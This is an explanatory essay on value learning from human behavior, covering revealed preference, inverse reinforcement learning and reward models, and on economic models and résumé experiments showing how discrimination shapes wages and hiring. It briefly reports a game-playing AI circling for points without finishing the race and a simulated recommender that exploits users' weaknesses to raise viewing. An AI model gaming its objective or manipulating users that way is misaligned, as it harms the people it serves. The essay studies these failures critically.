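# When Learning from Observed Human Behavior Entrenches the Injustices It Records

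## What does it mean for a machine to learn values from what people do?

Value learning aims to build machines that infer their goals from evidence about people, instead of following goals that programmers fixed in advance. Researchers took it up partly because fixed goals easily go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a system trained to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The system went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

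Evidence about people can include what they say, but much of the field relies on what they do, such as which routes they drive, which links they click, what wages they offer and whom they hire. Data on such behavior are plentiful, but they can also record past injustice. Employers have paid women less than men for comparable work and rejected applicants because of their race, and a machine may learn from the records of those decisions. If it takes those records as its target, it can repeat the old unfairness in new decisions and help perpetuate it. Whether observed choices are a legitimate target therefore depends on what a choice is evidence of, which economists were debating long before machine learning existed.

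### Choices as evidence of preference

In the 1930s, economists explained what people buy by the utility, roughly the satisfaction, they expect from it, but nobody could measure utility. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop utility and rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices alone. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the practical aim was to tell from a shopper's choices whether a change in prices had left them better or worse off.

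The theory's core requirement is that choices be consistent. As Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*, someone who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is not. Hendrik Houthakker proved in 1950 that a stronger version of this condition has the same implications for demand as the older theory based on utility. The program had set out to abolish utility, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Here, a revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to someone because of what they chose from the options they had.

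Amartya Sen objected to this approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that we can infer a preference from a choice only by making assumptions about how and why the person chose, and those assumptions can't be drawn from the choice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in discussing Sen's later work. Erna, a dinner guest, politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket, but she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her behavior is reasonable, because she likes apples but does not take the last piece of fruit. Yet the consistency rule treats her choices as contradictory, since she ranks nothing above an apple in one case and an apple above nothing in the other. An observer who saw only the first dinner and knew nothing of manners would conclude that she does not care for apples.

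Beliefs cause the same problem. Beck discusses the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from this that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam will choose to eat next.

Some economists reply that "preference" in their models only names a pattern in choices and makes no claim about anyone's mind. That definition may be adequate for forecasting demand, though Beck argues that it fails even there. It is not much help for value learning, because a machine that will act on people's behalf needs information about what is worth bringing about, and a summary of their past choices does not provide it.

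### Inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known technical version of the idea is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The system then uses trial and error to find a policy, or rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and infers the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for doing this, assuming that the observed behavior is optimal.

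People are not optimal, so later researchers replaced the perfect chooser with a noisy one. Their standard formula is

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, and U(a) is the utility that the person expects from it. The exponential function, exp, is e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets, and ∝ means "is proportional to". One computes exp(βU) for every option and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the choice is random when β is zero, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option.

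If a commuter can go by train or bus, and the train is better for her by one unit of utility, she takes the train on about 73 days in 100 when β is 1 and about 95 when β is 3. A learning system reverses this calculation. From a record of 73 train days and 27 bus days, it infers that β times the difference in utility is about 1.

The formula accounts for random errors but not for systematic bias. Random errors average out over many observations, but a systematic bias leans the same way each time, so a learner that relies on the formula will count it as a preference. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models of behavior in the field, all of which essentially assume that people are roughly optimal, and concludes that these models are wrong in most real situations.

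Developers make the same assumption when they train language models partly on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many such marks to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The formula above, applied to two options, connects the marks to the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this method and inverse reinforcement learning both treat human choices as approximately maximizing a reward. The rater's choice of answer plays the same role as the commuter's choice of train, and it deserves the same suspicion if the rater was hurried or prejudiced.

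### Many goals fit the same conduct

Even a perfect record of perfect choices doesn't determine the reward behind them, because many different reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. The simplest example, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, every course of action is equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible tie-breaker, but it is the designer's choice rather than something learned from the data.

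Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. More observation can resolve some of the rest. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for one class of noisy choosers, a learner can determine the reward up to a constant by watching the same person in sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future. Their proof assumes the learner already knows how the person turns rewards into actions.

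Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including foresight, habit, mistakes and bias. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's behavior, or policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R. They proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof is simply to choose a planner that produces the behavior regardless of the reward.

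A commuter who takes the train every day may want to take the train and be good at getting what she wants. She may also want nothing in particular and act from fixed habit, or she may loathe the train and always choose what she likes least. The noisy-choice formula allows this last possibility because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. Researchers rule it out by assuming that β cannot be negative. They are surely right to, but they could not have learned this from observing train journeys, however many they recorded.

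Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, fails here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. The absurd pairs, such as the commuter who wants nothing, are among the simplest that fit, and the pair with both signs reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. They also conjecture that any sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their support for this is that real biases are irregular. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible pair to the one with both signs reversed. The results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and nobody has defined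 "reasonable" exactly.

They concluded that a learner needs data and what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. People make these assumptions all the time, which is why they can often agree about what a stranger wants. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples: a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry, moral values outrank tastes, and a person may want an idealized version of their own preferences, with unconscious prejudice removed. The last example is important for records of pay and hiring, because without an assumption like this, a learner has no grounds for treating prejudice as a mistake rather than a goal.

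Gorman and Armstrong also simulated the harm a mix-up can do. In their model, a system recommends one video a day, and whether the user finishes it depends equally on how well it suits their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. A fully informed system that aimed for completed viewings got them about 77% of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that aimed for users' preferences got completed viewings only about 46% of the time, but left users better off. The sizes of the gain and loss depend on numbers the modelers chose, so they aren't estimates for any real platform, but the model does show how a system can predict behavior better and serve people worse.

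Circumstances can also keep people's behavior from reflecting their preferences, and these circumstances often differ between groups. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes two hypothetical scientists reviewing papers for a conference. One, a professor with a light teaching load, writes 800 words per review. The other, a postdoctoral researcher who works 60 hours a week and reviews at midnight, writes 400. The postdoc may be just as expert and care just as much. A system that treats length as a sign of thoroughness will learn more from the professor's habits and serve the professor better. The professor then uses it more and supplies still more data.

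### Gabriel's objections

Gabriel doubts that a machine should aim to satisfy the preferences people reveal through behavior, even if someone overcame these problems and could infer them without error. He grants that revealed preference has advantages: the data are accessible, economists have studied the method thoroughly, and a machine that relies on it can respond to people in real time. But he finds it unclear why such preferences should have any authority over what a machine ought to do. They also provide no guidance for situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies, where a good decision may matter most.

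Gabriel then names three kinds of preference that make bad targets. People want things that harm them, for example out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Drawing on Sen, he argues that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less because they believe they are entitled only to what they have. A machine that serves such preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

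Better information might prevent some of the self-harm, but it does little about malice, or about a woman who has never asked for higher pay because nobody in her position ever got it. Setting people's choices aside is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that paternalism is hard to avoid when outsiders decide which of a person's preferences count. Gabriel concludes that no machine becomes ethical "just by learning from people's existing choices", because people can be mistaken, and facts about what they do don't settle the value question of what they ought to do. He goes on to consider other targets, including informed preferences and moral principles.

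### Two wages and three readings

Suppose a retailer pays its shop staff, most of whom are women, £11 an hour and its warehouse staff, most of whom are men, £12. An assessor has scored both jobs for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and the totals are equal, so the jobs are work of equal value. A learning system that will advise on pay has only the two wages as data, not the assessor's scores or the sex of the staff.

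If a wage is the worth of an hour's work, plus a premium when workers are hard to find, minus a discount when employers undervalue the people who mostly do the job, then at least three interpretations fit the wage data exactly.

| Reading | Shop wage | Warehouse wage | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work is worth more | £11 | £12 | Keep the gap |
| Warehouse workers are scarcer | £11 | £11 + £1 premium | Keep the gap while the shortage lasts |
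| Women's work is discounted | £12 − £1 discount | £12 | Raise shop pay to £12 |

Mixtures of these readings also fit, as long as the difference in worth, the scarcity premium and the discount add up to £1, for example 20p, 30p and 50p. Collecting the same two wages from ten thousand more retailers wouldn't help, because all the readings would fit their wages equally well. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to wages. In the top row, the employer values the jobs differently and pays accordingly. In the bottom row, the employer values them equally, but something between valuing and paying takes £1 off.

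Other kinds of evidence could narrow the possible explanations. If warehouse posts stand empty for months while shop posts fill in a day, scarcity becomes more plausible. The assessor's scores count against the idea that warehouse work is worth more. But those scores depend on someone's judgment of how much skill or effort should count, which is the kind of normative assumption that wages cannot provide.

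Even if the machine found out why the wages differ, no fact about the employer would settle which of these readings it may adopt as a value. A shortage is a good reason to pay warehouse staff more this year, but a system that stored the premium as a value would keep paying it after the shortage ended. The discount might be a habit that the employer would disown on noticing it, or it might be what the employer wants, a possibility that economists include in their models of discrimination. If the employer does want it, a flawless learner would correctly report it as one of the employer's values.

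## How does discrimination get into wages and choices?

Economists have several models in which equally able people end up with unequal pay. The models differ in what they assume employers want and know, and what alternatives workers have. Most can reproduce the £1 gap between the retailer's two wages, but each traces it to a different cause. A learning system has much better reason to copy the gap when it results from some of these causes than from others.

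In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) defines discrimination as treating ostensibly equal people differently because of their observable identity alone. She adds that one often has to specify how they are equal. In most of the models below, they are equally productive, meaning that an hour of their work is worth the same to the employer.

### Employers who pay to avoid people

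Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) describes what economists now call taste-based discrimination, in which people treat a group worse because they dislike dealing with it, even when this costs them money. Suppose men and women do the same job equally well, but men earn £12 an hour and women £11. An employer who dislikes employing women acts as if a woman's wage w were w(1 + d), where d measures the strength of the dislike. If d is 0.05, a woman seems to cost £11.55 an hour, which is still less than a man, so the employer hires women. If d is 0.15, she seems to cost £12.65, so the employer hires men and pays £1 an hour more than necessary. If d is about 0.09, the employer is indifferent, because 11 × 1.09 is roughly 12.

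The gap therefore measures the prejudice of the marginal employer, not the average one. If women are 40% of the workforce, the least prejudiced employers, who offer 40% of the jobs, will hire them all, and the gap has to be just wide enough to get the most prejudiced of these employers to hire women. The remaining employers could have a d of 0.1 or 10 without changing either wage. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if prejudice is fairly rare, the marginal employer has none, and competition equalizes pay. A learner that saw only wages in such a market could not detect the employers who refuse to hire women.

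The Open University's *Economics explains discrimination in the labour market* points out that Becker took the prejudice as given. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, summarizes his argument that employers with a taste for discrimination against women forgo profits to indulge it, and that competition should drive discrimination out in the long run. An unprejudiced rival pays £11 for work that costs its competitors £12, so it can undercut them, grow and hire more women, which pushes women's wages up until the gap closes.

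Kenneth Arrow used this to object that if Becker was right about employers, the wage gaps Becker wanted to explain should be temporary. Reynolds, in *Economic Theory and Racial Wage Differentials*, went further and argued that no mechanism in the economics literature could sustain a racial wage gap against employers who want only profit.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, Gary Becker thought competition would strongly reduce discrimination but not eliminate it, partly because customers can be prejudiced too. If shoppers avoid Black sales staff, an unprejudiced shop owner loses money by hiring them. An encyclopedia entry, *Discrimination, Taste For*, notes that this discrimination can continue as long as customers will pay for their prejudice. Co-workers may also demand higher pay to work alongside people they dislike. Employers can avoid that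 cost by segregating jobs, which doesn't necessarily lower anyone's pay.

Prejudiced employers may also survive because finding a job takes time. Onuchic describes a 1995 model by Dan Black in which some employers refuse to hire Black workers, or will hire them only at a discount. Black workers can then expect to search longer for a good offer, so it makes sense for them to accept a lower one. Unprejudiced employers notice that they can recruit Black workers for less, and they cut their offers too. Anyone learning from wages would therefore still find the discount after removing every prejudiced employer from the data.

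Prejudiced owners may not want to leave the market. The MIT notes cite Charles and Guryan (2008), who observed that an owner who sells his business has to find other work, possibly alongside the people he wanted to avoid. He may prefer to stay in business and accept a smaller profit.

### Employers who judge people by averages

Discrimination doesn't require dislike. In statistical discrimination, an employer treats individuals according to the believed average of their group because information about each individual is poor. Edmund Phelps set out the standard model in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write its central formula as

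predicted skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

Here γ, the test's reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than error. It ranges from zero for a useless test, where only the group average counts, to one for a perfect test, where the group average has no effect.

Suppose the test's reliability, γ, is 0.5, and the average skill is 70 for men and 60 for women. If a man and a woman both score 80, the employer predicts a skill of 75 for the man and 70 for the woman, and pays them accordingly. These predictions are the best available on this information, but they underpay skilled women more than equally skilled men. A woman whose true skill is 80 will, on average, be paid as if her skill were 70, while a man with the same skill will be paid as if his were 75. A more reliable test would narrow the gap. With a reliability of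 0.9, the predictions for a score of 80 would be 79 for the man and 78 for the woman.

Aigner and Cain argued that this was not economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity and less able women gain what able women lose. They also found it disconcerting that Phelps had assumed a difference in average ability, since discrimination is supposed to mean unequal pay for equal ability.

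A gap can arise without that assumption if the test is less reliable for one group. Aigner and Cain mention that the SAT, the American college admissions test, had predicted college grades less accurately for Black students than for white students. Suppose both groups average 70, but reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A score of 80 then gives a predicted skill of 78 in the first group and 74 in the second, and a score of 60 gives 62 and 66. These differences cancel out if pay follows predicted skill, but not if the employer promotes only people with a predicted skill of at least 76, because the first group then needs a score of 77.5 and the second needs 85. Fewer people in the second group get promoted, although the group is just as able.

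Some readers take Phelps's model as a defense of discrimination, arguing that employers are only making efficient use of poor information. Onuchic replies that the quality of that information is often a choice. An employer who could buy a better test and doesn't is partly responsible for the resulting predictions.

### Employers who are wrong

Phelps assumed that employers know the true group averages. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption by arguing that competition should weed out employers who get the averages wrong. They thought mistaken beliefs were an even less plausible explanation of lasting discrimination than prejudice, because prejudiced employers at least get some satisfaction in return for the money they lose.

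Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, take mistaken beliefs more seriously and show how easily researchers confuse them with prejudice. Suppose a manager uses the test with a reliability of 0.5 and hires men who score at least 80 but only women who score at least 90. He may believe that men average 70 and women 60, and hire anyone with a predicted skill of at least 75. Or he may believe that both average 70 but require a predicted skill of 80 from women and 75 from men, because he dislikes employing women. He may also combine the two, believing that women average 65 and requiring 77.5 from them. His decisions would be the same in all three cases, so researchers could not tell from them which explanation is right, however many they observed.

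The manager may have set a higher hurdle for women because he sincerely but wrongly believed that they averaged 60. Researchers who look at performance often miss this possibility. If men and women have the same average skill, they infer that the manager is prejudiced, since an accurate belief could not explain the higher hurdle. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Forty-nine tested whether the source of discrimination was taste or belief, and only seven tested for mistaken beliefs.

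They also ran an experiment in which participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a series of questions, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had, if anything, done slightly better. The employers had also predicted that Americans would do much worse, and this error accounted for most of the gap, which the standard method would attribute to prejudice against Americans. When the researchers gave them the true averages, the employers corrected for the error when making offers to ten more workers. A stylized task like this doesn't show how common such errors are among real employers, but it shows that the standard method can lead to the wrong conclusion.

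Employers' mistakes about workers can last in jobs that provide little feedback. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm chooses between two workers who look almost equally good. In research, news about a worker is mostly good, such as a grant or a publication. If the favored researcher produces none, the firm's opinion of her falls and the other soon gets a chance. For a night guard or an airline pilot, the news is mostly bad. The firm keeps the favored worker until something goes wrong and may never find out how good the other one is, so a tiny difference in first impressions can produce very different careers.

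### Expectations that come true

Arrow asked where differences in group averages come from. If employers judge skill partly by group, their expectations affect whether the skill is worth acquiring. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this idea in a model of two initially identical groups. Workers decide whether to invest in training. Employers can't see who has trained, so they assign the better job based on each worker's group and an imperfect test result.

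Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Trained workers pass the test a quarter of the time, untrained workers fail it three quarters of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth £8,000 to a worker. Training costs are spread evenly from nothing to £10,000 among both men and women. Employers promote anyone who is more likely than not to have trained.

If employers expect 60% of men to train, a man with an unclear result has an 82% chance of being trained, so they promote him. Training therefore raises a man's chance of promotion from 25% to 100%, which is worth £6,000 to him, and 60% of men can train for less than that. If employers expect only 20% of women to train, a woman with an unclear result has a 43% chance of being trained, so they promote only women who pass. Training then raises a woman's chance of promotion from zero to 25%, which is worth £2,000 to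 her, and 20% of women can train for less than that. Employers' expectations are correct for both groups, but women train less often than men only because employers expected them to.

In this model, employers and women would both be better off if employers expected more of women. But no employer can bring that about alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury found that a rule requiring equal promotion rates would sometimes break the pattern. In other cases, employers still expect less of the disadvantaged group and comply by lowering the standard for it, which can weaken its members' reason to train.

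This case is a worse problem for a system that learns from data than a mistaken belief is. Better performance records would show that the manager was wrong to believe women averaged 60. In Coate and Loury's model, performance records confirm the stereotype, so even a system that predicted skill perfectly would give employers good reason to keep discriminating.

### Closed jobs and weak bargaining positions

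The retailer's men and women mostly do different jobs, and Barbara Bergmann's crowding thesis begins with this kind of separation. As the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2020) explains, Bergmann argued in 1971 that employers excluded Black men from well-paid jobs for which they were qualified. These men had to compete for other jobs, and the larger supply of workers lowered the pay there. She later found a similar mechanism affecting women.

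Suppose the hourly wage in each of two labor markets is 20 − L/10 pounds, where L is the number of workers in that market. The wage falls as L rises because employers fill their most valuable posts first. If 160 equally able workers can move freely, 80 settle in each market and everyone earns £12. If five women are then shut out of the first market and move to the second, the 75 workers left in the first earn £12.50 and the 85 in the second earn £11.50, so excluding five people changes the wages of all 160 and creates a £1 gap between the markets.

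The employers in the crowded market need not be prejudiced or hold false beliefs. They pay £11.50 because that is what one more worker is worth to them. A study that compared pay with the value of output would find no underpayment in either market, because the exclusion changed how many people were available to do the work, which changed the work's value.

Becker's competition argument applies here too, because an employer in the first market could profit by hiring one of the excluded women for, say, £12. Something has to keep the women out, such as a union rule, a law or a custom. Onuchic describes a model by Pęski and Szentes in which custom is enough. Even if nobody dislikes the other group, people refuse profitable partnerships with its members because they expect their own group to shun them afterward.

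Employers may also have power over wages. In the models so far, workers can usually find a similar job elsewhere, so an employer who underpays them loses them. An employer with few rivals can underpay workers with less risk of losing them, which economists call monopsony. George von Furstenberg contrasts Becker with Lester Thurow, who attributed wage discrimination against Black workers to white people holding this sort of power.

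Suppose that raising pay by 1% attracts ε% more workers. An employer who wants one more worker must offer a higher wage, and must pay it to the existing staff as well. The full cost of the extra worker is therefore w(1 + 1/ε), and the employer keeps hiring until this equals the marginal revenue product (MRP), the revenue that the worker adds. Rearranging gives

w = MRP × ε / (1 + ε)

If every worker brings in £13.20 an hour, a group with an ε of 10 earns £12 and a group with an ε of 5 earns £11. The group with the lower ε might be women who can work only near their children's school, where there are few employers, or women whom other employers refuse to hire, as in Dan Black's model. Competition does not put this employer at a disadvantage, because it is already maximizing profit. Raising women's pay to £12 would close the gap, but men and women would both still earn £1.20 an hour less than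 they bring in.

### Shortages and unpleasant work

Pay can also differ without any unfairness. If few people can drive a forklift and many warehouses need drivers, employers have to outbid each other. The higher wage then encourages more people to learn, and the premium shrinks as they do.

Unpleasant work is another such reason. If the warehouse is freezing and the shift starts at four in the morning, people who could work in the shop instead will want extra pay, which economists call a compensating differential. It has to be large enough to attract the last worker the employer needs, so if that person would put up with the conditions for an extra £1 an hour, the warehouse pays £12 and the shop £11. Neither group is worse off, at least at the margin, because the £1 compensates for a real hardship. If this explanation is right, cold, early shifts should earn a similar premium in workplaces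 where men do both jobs, or women do both.

A third explanation, proposed by some economists, is that women who expect to leave work for a time to raise children choose occupations that need less training and in which skills fade less during an absence. Employers also expect these absences, so they are less inclined to train women. *Occupational Segregation and the Earnings Gap* objects that this explanation assumes that people's occupations, and the pay differences between occupations, are not products of discrimination.

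The same objection applies to shortages. In the crowding example, workers in the first market are scarce, and an employer there who offered less than £12.50 would lose staff. But they are scarce because someone shut five women out, so showing that a premium reflects scarcity doesn't show that it is free of discrimination.

### Fair rules, unfair records

Suppose the retailer now adopts a pay rule that ignores sex: £11 an hour, plus 25p for each year of experience as a supervisor. A man with four years' experience gets £12. A woman of the same ability, whose previous employers never let women supervise, gets £11. The retailer now pays men and women with the same record the same wage, but the gap between these two workers is still £1 an hour.

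*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) divides total discrimination, which is different treatment of equally qualified people, into two parts. Direct discrimination is different treatment of people with the same observable records. Systemic discrimination comes from decisions made elsewhere that have shaped people's records or skills. The retailer's rule involves no direct discrimination, so the whole £1 is systemic.

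One legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule was the same for everyone, but Black workers were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schooling, and the diploma had no bearing on whether they could do the jobs. Comparing Black and white workers with the same education would not have revealed the problem.

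Whether the £1 gap is discrimination depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren, Hull and Imas insist that researchers have to choose a definition. That choice is another normative assumption, which wage records can't settle. If four years of supervising made the man no better at his present job, the two workers are equally productive now, and the gap is discrimination by that standard. If the experience did make him better, they are not equally productive now, and the gap counts as discrimination only if researchers compare the workers as they were before anyone refused her a chance.

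People may not correct for unequal records even when they know how the records came about. In one experiment, hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs. Some résumés with distinctively Black names listed as much work experience as those with distinctively white names, while others listed less, in line with an earlier study of how often employers turned Black applicants away. The managers knew about that study. They rated Black and white applicants with similar experience about equally, but rated Black applicants with less experience about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than white applicants. Nearly all of that gap came from the difference in experience.

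The 2025 version by Bohren, Hull and Imas describes how such gaps build up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminate more against inexperienced workers, which makes experience harder to get, and later employers reward experience heavily. These later employers can pass on the earlier discrimination even if they are entirely even-handed themselves.

### What a learner would be learning

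*Preference, Prejudice, and Difference*, a 1979 article in the magazine *Regulation*, argued that an observer cannot tell whether a choice based on race comes from a preference, a wish to avoid gathering more information, or a real difference between groups. A learning system with a record of wages has the same problem, because what a lower wage is evidence of depends on which of these explanations is true.

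| Cause of the gap | What the gap reflects | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | A preference of the marginal employer | More unprejudiced employers |
| Unreliable test | A belief that is right on average | A better test, for people of equal skill |
| Mistaken belief | A false belief | Accurate information |
| Low expectations | A belief that became true because employers acted on it | Employers changing their standards together |
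| Crowding | A constraint on which jobs people can enter | Opening the closed jobs |
| Wage-setting power | A constraint on which employers people can turn to | More employers within reach |
| Shortage | A real cost, perhaps with an unfair origin | More trained workers |
| Unpleasant conditions | A real cost | Better conditions |

Only dislike is a preference in the sense that value learning needs, and it belongs to employers rather than to the women it harms. It is a preference about how other people should fare, and Gabriel questioned whether a machine should act on preferences of that kind.

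Beliefs belong in what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, the part of a person that turns wants into actions. The manager who wrongly believes that women average 60 wants skilled staff, and a system that served this aim would correct his estimate. If the system instead recorded his higher standard for women as one of his values, it would keep applying that standard after he had learned better. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues suggest ways to distinguish mistaken beliefs from values, such as asking employers what they believe, or giving them accurate figures and seeing whether their decisions change. These methods would not expose the stereotype in Coate and Loury's model, because the employers' beliefs in that model are already accurate.

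Constraints make workers' choices misleading as well as employers'. If a woman takes a shop job at £11 when the warehouse won't hire her, her choice shows that she prefers the job to her other options, such as unemployment, but not whether she would rather work in the warehouse. A system that treated her choice as evidence that she likes shop work might steer other women into the already crowded market for shop jobs and lower wages there further.

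Real costs are the best candidates for copying because an employer who ignores them will be short of staff, but they should be copied only while they last.

Pay systems seldom get data that separate these causes. What a trained system then does depends partly on what it predicts. According to *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022), predicting past hiring decisions carries prejudice forward, while predicting the performance of those hired can reverse it. It is also uncertain how much of real pay gaps each cause explains. *Race Discrimination*, a 2020 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, found substantial evidence that discrimination exists but little knowledge of how much of the disparity between groups it explains.

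## How much past unfairness does a market wage carry?

American women who worked full time in 2025 earned a median of $1,089 a week, 82.1% of the men's median of $1,326, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026). The women and men differed in their jobs, hours and experience, so discrimination could account for most of the gap or very little of it. An employer's own wage records are just as ambiguous. Researchers have tried to find out more by running experiments on employers and, where they can't, by adjusting the statistics or studying what happens when the law changes.

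### Identical résumés with different names

Comparing real applicants is difficult because employers see things that researchers don't. If a firm turns down a Black applicant and hires a white one with the same degree, the white applicant may have had better references. In a correspondence experiment, researchers avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names.

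Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They used birth certificates to find names much more common among Black people than white people, or the reverse. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

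Stronger résumés also helped white applicants more. They raised the callback rate from about 8.5% to nearly 11% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and that smaller increase could easily be chance. A system trained to predict these callbacks would learn that qualifications count for less on a Black applicant's résumé. It would be right about how these employers respond to résumés without having learned anything about the applicants' ability.

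Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. The experiment can't show whether employers disliked Black applicants or made assumptions about their skills. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought existing economic models explained their findings poorly. They also pointed out that a callback is not a job or a wage, that some employers may not have noticed the race a name implied, and that many people find work through friends rather than ads.

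Four résumés are too few to show whether a particular employer discriminates. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, therefore sent nearly 84,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, trying up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. The companies contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate. This 9% gap is much smaller than the 50% gap in the earlier experiment, perhaps because very large companies are less biased.

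The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should misidentify only about one of them. The researchers later named some companies. WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* reports that AutoNation, a used car retailer, contacted presumed white applicants 43% more often than Black ones. The data can't rule out that all of the other 85 companies also favored white names at least slightly.

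Some patterns fit Becker's theory of prejudice. Racial gaps were smaller at more profitable companies and larger in industries where workers deal with other people a lot. They were also much smaller at companies that handled recruitment centrally, which suggests that hiring procedures matter. These are correlations, though, because the experiment did not vary profits or procedures.

Average contact rates for men and women were about equal, but companies differed widely in which gender they favored. Clothing stores tended to favor women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to favor men. A shop and a warehouse with these preferences could together call back men and women at the same rate and still fill the £11 jobs with women and the £12 jobs with men.

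The effect of discrimination on wages is hard to infer from these results. If only a few employers discriminate, market pay may hardly change, as Becker's model implies. But Kline and colleagues note that discrimination can affect pay substantially if the most biased companies also pay the best.

### From a missed callback to a lower wage

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, studied which jobs have the largest callback gaps. In 2016 and 2017 they sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 US job ads. In management, callback rates for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18% to 28% lower than for otherwise identical white men. The gap between Black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management, compared with 1.7 in office and administrative support.

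Braun and colleagues attribute this to discretion. An employer can check whether a clerk has a certificate, but has to form an impression of whether someone will make a good manager, which leaves more room for stereotypes. To test this, they randomly added credentials, such as a sales internship or programming and data-analysis skills, to some résumés. In jobs with more routine tasks, where employers can rely more on verifiable criteria, these credentials narrowed the gap with white men by about four points, roughly enough to close it. In jobs that depend on judgment, the credentials didn't narrow the gap at all. The researchers could randomize credentials but not the jobs' tasks, so some other feature of judgment-based jobs may explain the difference.

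Analytical and social skills have become more valuable, so missing out on jobs that use them can cost a worker a lot of money. Callback discrimination could then create a pay gap even if every employer paid men and women, or Black and white staff, equally for the same job.

Hiring discrimination can also affect later applications. Bohren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with companies in the car industry, where Kline and colleagues had found the most racial discrimination. Among applicants with no work experience, those with white names were 13 percentage points, or 90%, more likely to get a callback. Among applicants with one similar previous job, the gap was only 4 points. A study of only experienced applicants would understate the problem, because having that first job raised the chance of a callback by 10 points and white applicants were more likely to get it.

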